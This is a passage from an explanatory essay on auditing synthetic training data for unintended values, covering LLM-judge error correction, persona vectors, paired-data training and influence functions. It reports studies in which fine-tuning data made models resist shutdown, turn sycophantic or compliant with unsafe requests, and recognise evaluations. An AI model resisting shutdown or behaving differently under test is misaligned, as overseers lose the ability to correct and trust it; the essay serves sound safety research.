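4. Train small models on paired versions of the data.
5. Test the final model outside the subjects that the data covers.

If the last step turns up something nobody predicted, the developer can try to trace it back to the documents responsible.

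### Writing down the intended lessons

The list of aims has to be written before anyone looks for patterns in the data, because people who have already found a pattern can easily persuade themselves that they intended it. For lessons about antibiotics, the list might include correct facts about viruses, language for ten-year-olds, and characters who change their minds when they hear a good reason. It should also cover behavior that the lessons will show even if nobody plans it, such as what a patient does when the doctor gives no reason. "We have no view" is a useful entry because it establishes in advance that any pattern found in that behavior was not a stated aim.

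Comparing the list with the generation prompts can catch an unintended value before the model generates any text. For example, one of Cosmopedia's templates required uplifting endings, and a developer who didn't want them could easily have changed the template. But the list cannot reveal anything that the generating model adds on its own, or assumptions so familiar to the team that nobody thinks to write them down.

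### Measuring the text against human writing

An invented example compares 2,000 synthetic passages in which a learner disagrees with an authority, such as a doctor or a teacher, with 2,000 human-written passages about the same kind of disagreement. The two sets match in subject, reading age, format and length. A model judge reads every passage and marks those in which the learner has dropped the disagreement by the end. It marks 82 per cent of the synthetic passages and 62 per cent of the human ones.

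The 82 per cent would be hard to interpret alone, because a child who argues with a doctor about viruses is usually wrong. The 20-point difference is more informative. Its 95 per cent interval is

0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18/2000 + 0.62 × 0.38/2000)

The square root is 0.0138, so the interval runs from 17.3 to 22.7 points. Random variation in which passages were picked is therefore a poor explanation for the difference.

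This formula assumes that the passages are independent, but synthetic passages often are not. If the developer generated ten passages from each of 200 prompts, those from the same prompt will resemble one another. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between passages from the same prompt, the interval widens and runs from 16.5 to 23.5 points. That makes little difference here, but it could change the conclusion if the gap were small.

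A character may also yield because they were persuaded, rather than out of deference. If doctors in the synthetic stories explain themselves more often than doctors in the human stories, we would expect their patients to yield more often. The judge should therefore record whether the authority gave a reason and whether the authority was right. If the gap between synthetic and human stories remains among passages where no reason was given, it is much better evidence of deference.

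The comparison also depends on which human text is used. Content analysis of history books found that school textbooks have norms of their own, and the comparison won't detect a norm that appears equally often in both corpora. The human passages must also have been written by people, so pages from before chatbots became common are safer.

Counting works only for patterns that somebody thought to count. The categories should describe conduct, whereas most of those in *Value Imprint* described subject matter. The count in this example also covers only passages that contain a disagreement, so a generator that almost never produces disagreements could pass. The developer should therefore also record the number of disagreements per thousand lessons. Matched questions, like those used on censored models, are more suitable for detecting facts and viewpoints that the data leaves out. Counting visible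 features will not reveal a trait that passes through number sequences.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A model judge will sometimes mislabel a passage. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to correct for these errors. People first label a sample of passages that the judge has also labelled. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of yielding learners it labels correctly, and its specificity, which is the same share for learners who stand firm.

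Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.85. If the true rate of yielding is t, the judge will report

0.90t + 0.15(1 − t) = 0.15 + 0.75t

Solving for t gives (reported rate − 0.15)/0.75. This correction raises the synthetic rate from 82 to 89.3 per cent and the human rate from 62 to 62.7 per cent, so the gap grows from 20 to 26.7 points. The human rate hardly changes because it is close to 60 per cent. At a true rate of 60 per cent, the judge misses 6 yielding learners in every 100 passages and wrongly adds 6, so the two kinds of mistake cancel out.

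The corrected gap has an interval of 23.0 to 30.3 points if the two error rates are exact. In practice the error rates are estimates from a limited sample. If people had labelled 200 passages, half with yielding learners and half without, the interval would widen to about 21.8 to 31.5 points.

This comparison assumes that the judge errs equally on both corpora, which may be false. Generated stories tend to state outright that a child was sorry. A human author may instead have the child silently reach for her coat, and a judge could easily miss the remorse. The table shows how much the result depends on this assumption.

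| Judge's errors | Synthetic rate | Human rate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 62.0% | 20.0 |
| Sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.85 on both corpora | 89.3% | 62.7% | 26.7 |
| The same, except specificity 0.50 on synthetic text | 80.0% | 62.7% | 17.3 |
| The same, except sensitivity 0.70 on human text | 89.3% | 85.5% | About 4 |

The gap would vanish if sensitivity on human text were 0.68. The narrow interval around the original 20-point gap does not rule this out, because it reflects only sampling error.

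A judge's error rates can differ enough between models to reverse their ranking. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. But the judge was far worse at grading Gemma's answers, so its raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33.0 points behind. Another method, which used separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true figure.

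The safest course is to label a sample from each corpus and publish the judge's error rates on both. If the rates differ a lot, or if the judge does poorly on either corpus, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim rather than looking for a better formula.

### Blind spots that judges share

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels for each question. The models made so many of the same mistakes that the panel was worth about two independent votes. The best single judge matched or outperformed the whole panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11 per cent of the lost accuracy.

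Checking a training set with different kinds of program may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised grading models and found that both made errors in the same places, even when the researchers paid for each company's better version.

Shared mistakes matter most when the judge resembles the model it is checking. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges gave inflated scores to models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would give the same answer itself. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or family. For this reason, *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) warns against treating agreement between a judge and the audited model as independent verification.

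Asking the audited model about itself doesn't solve the problem. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's own description of itself, while human ratings of the same behaviour did not. A developer with only the judges' ratings and the self-report might wrongly take their agreement as confirmation.

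These studies mostly concern accuracy or personality ratings, but values raise a similar concern. A judge model trained on many examples of polite patients may treat Maya's apology as ordinary good manners. If the generator and the student model share this tendency, no model in the audit will flag the passage. Human labels can expose the problem, but only if the labelers see the apology differently. A group of doctors might not, so it would be wise to ask some patients too.

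### Predicting side effects by reading the data

After counting what is in the text, the developer must still work out what a model will learn from it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, provides the best evidence on how well people can do this by reading. It describes 6,575 fine-tuning datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways that are not obvious from their contents. One contains everyday questions and answers, but a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

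The team asked machine learning researchers to predict the effects of 64 of these datasets. Participants could read every example before choosing from a list of eight behaviours, which included acting distressed, resisting shutdown and writing as if in the 19th century. The 21 participants who passed an attention check made 168 predictions and were right 63 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, was right 86 per cent of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours and the team accepted any of them.

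| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the target behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Part of the model's lead comes from the answer it usually gave when it missed the target behaviour, which was resisting shutdown. Because 67 per cent of the datasets caused that behaviour, someone who gave this answer every time without reading the data would have been right slightly more often than the researchers. The stricter scoring in the second row is therefore a better measure of who understood the data, and the model still did much better than the researchers on it.

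A real audit is harder than this test because a developer has no list of possible effects and does not know whether the dataset has any, whereas the participants had a list and knew that every dataset had at least one. When a model auditor had to suggest four side effects without a list, none of its suggestions matched the target behaviour for 19 per cent of the whole collection. This figure may be slightly too high, since some suggestions could have described other effects that the dataset did have. The test also could not measure how often a reader raises false alarms about harmless data, because all 64 datasets had side effects.

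Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with surprising effects and kept the ones they found, so their collection of 6,575 shows that many such datasets exist but does not show how common they are. For the same reason, the 63 and 86 per cent figures do not measure how predictable an ordinary dataset is. To estimate how common such datasets are, a researcher would have to draw datasets at random from those that developers use, train a model on each, and test every model for the same behaviours.

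Asking a strong model to predict the training data's side effects is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and a wrong guess wastes only one test. The developer can show the model a few hundred lessons, ask for twenty possible side effects, and use the answers to decide what to test later. If the model doesn't predict a side effect, that is poor evidence that the data is safe.

### Screening by a model's internal activity

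Researchers can also use a model's internal activity to make predictions from text. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues developed persona vectors for this, which are directions in that activity that correspond to traits. To find a vector, researchers prompt a model to show a trait, then prompt it to suppress the trait, and subtract one pattern of activity from the other (*Where is the Mind?*, 2026). Chen's group made vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up), and found that they predicted how narrow fine-tuning would shift a model's personality. Adding a vector to a model's activity brought out the trait, and subtracting it suppressed the trait.

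A text's score for a trait is

s = a · v

where v is the persona vector and a is the model's activity averaged over the text. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses this score, taken from a single layer of the model. Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the sycophancy vector is (0.6, 0.8), a preferred answer produces the activity (3, 2) and the rejected answer produces (2, 1.5). Their scores are 3.4 and 2.4, so this pair pushes the model towards sycophancy by 1 unit. The auditor averages such differences over the whole dataset.

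Instruction data has no rejected answers, so the auditor can instead compare each answer with the one the model would have written before training on it. This baseline matters because training on an answer can make the model more deferential only if that answer is more deferential than the model's own.

To look for deference, an auditor could prompt a model to defer to experts, prompt it again to insist on reasons, and use the difference in its activations as the vector. The auditor could then score millions of lessons against this vector and have a person read the few hundred that score highest.

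But a direction may detect something simpler than the trait it is named for. A similar comparison by Sun and colleagues mostly detected a fall in refusals. A deference vector might likewise detect politeness, and scoring passages in which a patient politely refuses to back down would help check for this.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona vectors keep changing throughout pretraining, most of all early on. A vector from a finished model may therefore be a poor guide to what a model learns from a textbook passage early in pretraining. It should work better for data introduced late in training, as much synthetic text is.

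Persona vectors also require someone to name the trait first, but *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not. The researchers applied a sparse autoencoder, the tool OpenAI used to find its toxic persona, to Dolci, the fine-tuning data behind Olmo 3. They looked for groups of features that were more active on preferred answers than on rejected ones and predicted that training would strengthen those features. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to test the prediction.

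For features found across the dataset, the predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the actual changes. For particular kinds of prompt, they accounted for 58 per cent, partly because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, too little to change the model noticeably.

The screening also found problems that nobody had listed in advance. Dolci contained preferred answers that complied with unsafe requests, and the Llama model became less safe after training on it. The model also became more willing to go along with users' speculative ideas about physics instead of correcting them, which an auditor who searched only for flattery in personal advice would have missed.

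This is the most promising of the methods for predicting side effects, but it needs a preferred and a rejected answer to compare, and a textbook corpus has neither. The matched human passages might serve as the contrast, though the autoencoder would then also find every other difference between human and generated prose. Another model wrote the feature descriptions, so a person has to read examples to check that a description fits.

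### Training on paired versions

None of these predictions shows that the data changes a model. To test that, the developer needs two versions of the data that differ only in the suspect feature. In the example, a model could rewrite the synthetic passages so that learners yield in 62 per cent of them, as in the human set, while keeping the facts, characters and length the same. The experiments with Gemini's answers showed that rewriting is better than deleting. A third version, which the same model rewrites without changing who yields, would show whether the rewriting itself has an effect.

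Such edits can clearly show cause and effect. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) observed that "Okay" opens 83 per cent of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training data. The word had become a cue that made the base model reason. When the researchers replaced it with "chicken" in those traces and retrained the model, the new word triggered reasoning instead. This took only 10 billion tokens of mid-training, a tenth of what the released model had.

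The model learned that "Okay" means it is time to think, though no one intended to teach it this. It picked up the habit from the models that wrote the traces. The word is harmless, but a model could learn a habit of apologising in the same way.

Fine-tuning data takes less compute to test. Rosser and Lee approximated Olmo 3's fine-tuning by training a small set of added weights on a 1 per cent sample of the data. They found that many broad behaviours appeared even when they trained only on a narrow slice of it, such as coding examples. Their best guess is that almost any assistant-style data brings these behaviours out. If so, models trained on paired versions of the lessons would be equally deferential. The developer could then rule out the apologies as the cause, but the model would still be deferential.

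Chance differences between training runs are a more common problem. Ye and colleagues found that some of the side effects they had observed did not recur when they repeated training on the same data. To account for this, the developer could train three small models on each version of the lessons and measure how often each model backs down when someone claiming to be a doctor contradicts it.

| Training data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
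|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lessons | 44% | 47% | 41% | 44% |
| Lessons with less yielding | 36% | 40% | 38% | 38% |

The difference is 6 points, but with only three runs of each kind, the 95 per cent interval goes from 0.2 to 11.8. More training runs would narrow the interval, but thousands of extra test questions would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the training runs.

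The auditor can also test the whole procedure by planting a trait on purpose. Bhalla and colleagues found that rewriting 5 per cent of the examples in both stages of fine-tuning was enough to teach a model traits such as cheerfulness, formality and overconfidence. If an audit misses a trait planted at that rate, its failure to find other traits is little evidence that the training set contains none.

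Small models are only a partial guide to large ones. Ye and colleagues first measured the datasets' side effects on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, then fine-tuned five others, the largest with 14 billion. All five showed the same effect for 72 per cent of the datasets, but for only 53 per cent of those whose effects none of the model auditors had predicted. Small models are therefore less reliable for unpredicted effects, which most need testing. All of these models are also much smaller than the leading ones. A small model can even learn the opposite of what larger models learn, as the smallest Flan-PaLM did.

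### Testing the final model outside the taught subject

Tests on antibiotics can show that the training worked, but unintended effects may appear in any other subject. To check for deference to experts, the developer should test subjects such as law, car repair and history, using pairs of conversations that differ only in who the user claims to be. For example, two users can make the same false claim about a drug, with only one saying "I'm a doctor." If the model gives in only to that user, it is deferring to the stated profession. The developer should also include experts who are right, because otherwise a model that had learned to contradict every expert would pass.

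The tests should also put the model in Dr Harris's position, with a user who questions its answer, to see whether it treats the user as ignorant.

To estimate what will happen on other subjects, the developer can use the straight line from *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, which has the form

Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_in)

where p_in is how often the trait appears on the taught subject and p_out is how often it appears elsewhere. Φ⁻¹ stretches out rates near 0 and 100 per cent, and α and β are numbers that the researcher measures. If α is −0.5 and β is 0.6, a model that shows the trait half the time on the taught subject will show it about 31 per cent of the time elsewhere.

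The researchers then measured the line on four models and used it to predict a fifth. The predictions typically accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in sycophancy and 67 per cent of the variation in unsafe advice. Models were about as sycophantic on other subjects as on the subject where they had learned it. If deference to experts behaves like sycophancy, a developer who sees it in conversations about medicine should expect about as much in conversations about law. But individual models can depart from the pattern. Unsafe advice about extreme sports spread to medical questions much less in an Olmo 3 model than in the other four.

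Testing the finished model is the only step that checks the effects of all its training, including traits that leave no visible sign in the data. But tests cover only the situations that somebody thinks of, and a trait may appear under one system prompt and not another. The model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. When Bhalla and colleagues trained a model on Dolci, it became better at recognising questions from well-known evaluations. Some of the test conversations should therefore be new and look like ordinary use.

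### Tracing a behaviour to documents

If the final model defers to doctors and the paired lessons did not cause it, the developer needs to know where else to look. Influence functions estimate how much each training document contributed to a given answer. A common form of the calculation is

influence = g_answer · H⁻¹ g_document

Each g is a gradient, the list of small changes to the model's weights that would make the answer or the document more likely. H⁻¹ adjusts for how strongly different weights affect the model. A positive result means the two lists broadly match, so training on the document should have made the answer more likely. The two-weight model of subliminal learning uses the same logic.

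*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. It reported that patterns of influence change with a model's size. It studied only pretraining, so its results concern how a model became able to give an answer, not why a finished assistant gave it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* later made calculating influence practical for a model with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens.

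In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, a team led from Georgia Tech (Matlin, Chakraborty et al., 2026) used that method to find out where Olmo 3 learned to reason about social situations. They considered the scores for single documents too noisy to trust, so they sampled 5.68 million documents and averaged the scores within 576 categories, each combining one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats. They did this for four benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about everyday social situations, ARC-Challenge tests scientific reasoning, and the other two test knowledge of social science and of STEM subjects.

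SocialIQA's pattern of influence across the categories was unlike that of the other benchmarks, with a correlation of at most 0.22 with any of them. Answers on SocialIQA depended more on literature, social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads, while answers on the other three benchmarks depended more on technical documentation. Models therefore seem to learn about social science and about how a friend will feel from different kinds of text.

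Influence scores are estimates, so the team tested them by making the model "unlearn" documents, or training it to predict them less well. If the scores are right, unlearning the most influential documents on a topic should do more damage than unlearning random documents on the same topic. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the study, reports the results.

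| Benchmark | Extra loss of accuracy, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| STEM knowledge | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| Social science knowledge | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The scores passed this test for social reasoning, though the effect was small. They did not clearly pass for either kind of knowledge, and for ARC-Challenge the random documents mattered slightly more than the supposedly influential ones. An auditor applying the method to a new behaviour could not predict which of these outcomes they would get.

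Unlearning is also an imperfect test. According to *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), an unlearned behaviour can return when the model trains on unrelated facts, and unlearning can damage neighbouring knowledge. The paper also notes that a benchmark measures only one facet of an ability. The four benchmarks in the Olmo study are multiple-choice tests of ability, so they provide little evidence about whether influence functions can trace a value.

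To trace deference, an auditor would replace the benchmark questions with conversations in which the model defers to a doctor. The auditor might find that parenting advice contributed more than medical forums, which would give the developer a category to edit and test but would not show that Maya's story was responsible. The developer also needs to know exactly what the model trained on, and Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) presents Olmo 3 as one of the few models for which outsiders can find this out.

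The Olmo study used about 37,000 GPU-hours, including sorting and unlearning documents. That is roughly enough for two of the pretraining runs by Tice and colleagues, whose models were about the same size. A developer who already suspects one part of the data could use the same compute to train a model without it, and would get more direct evidence. Influence functions make more sense when nobody suspects a particular part of the data, or when an auditor wants to trace many behaviours through the same corpus.
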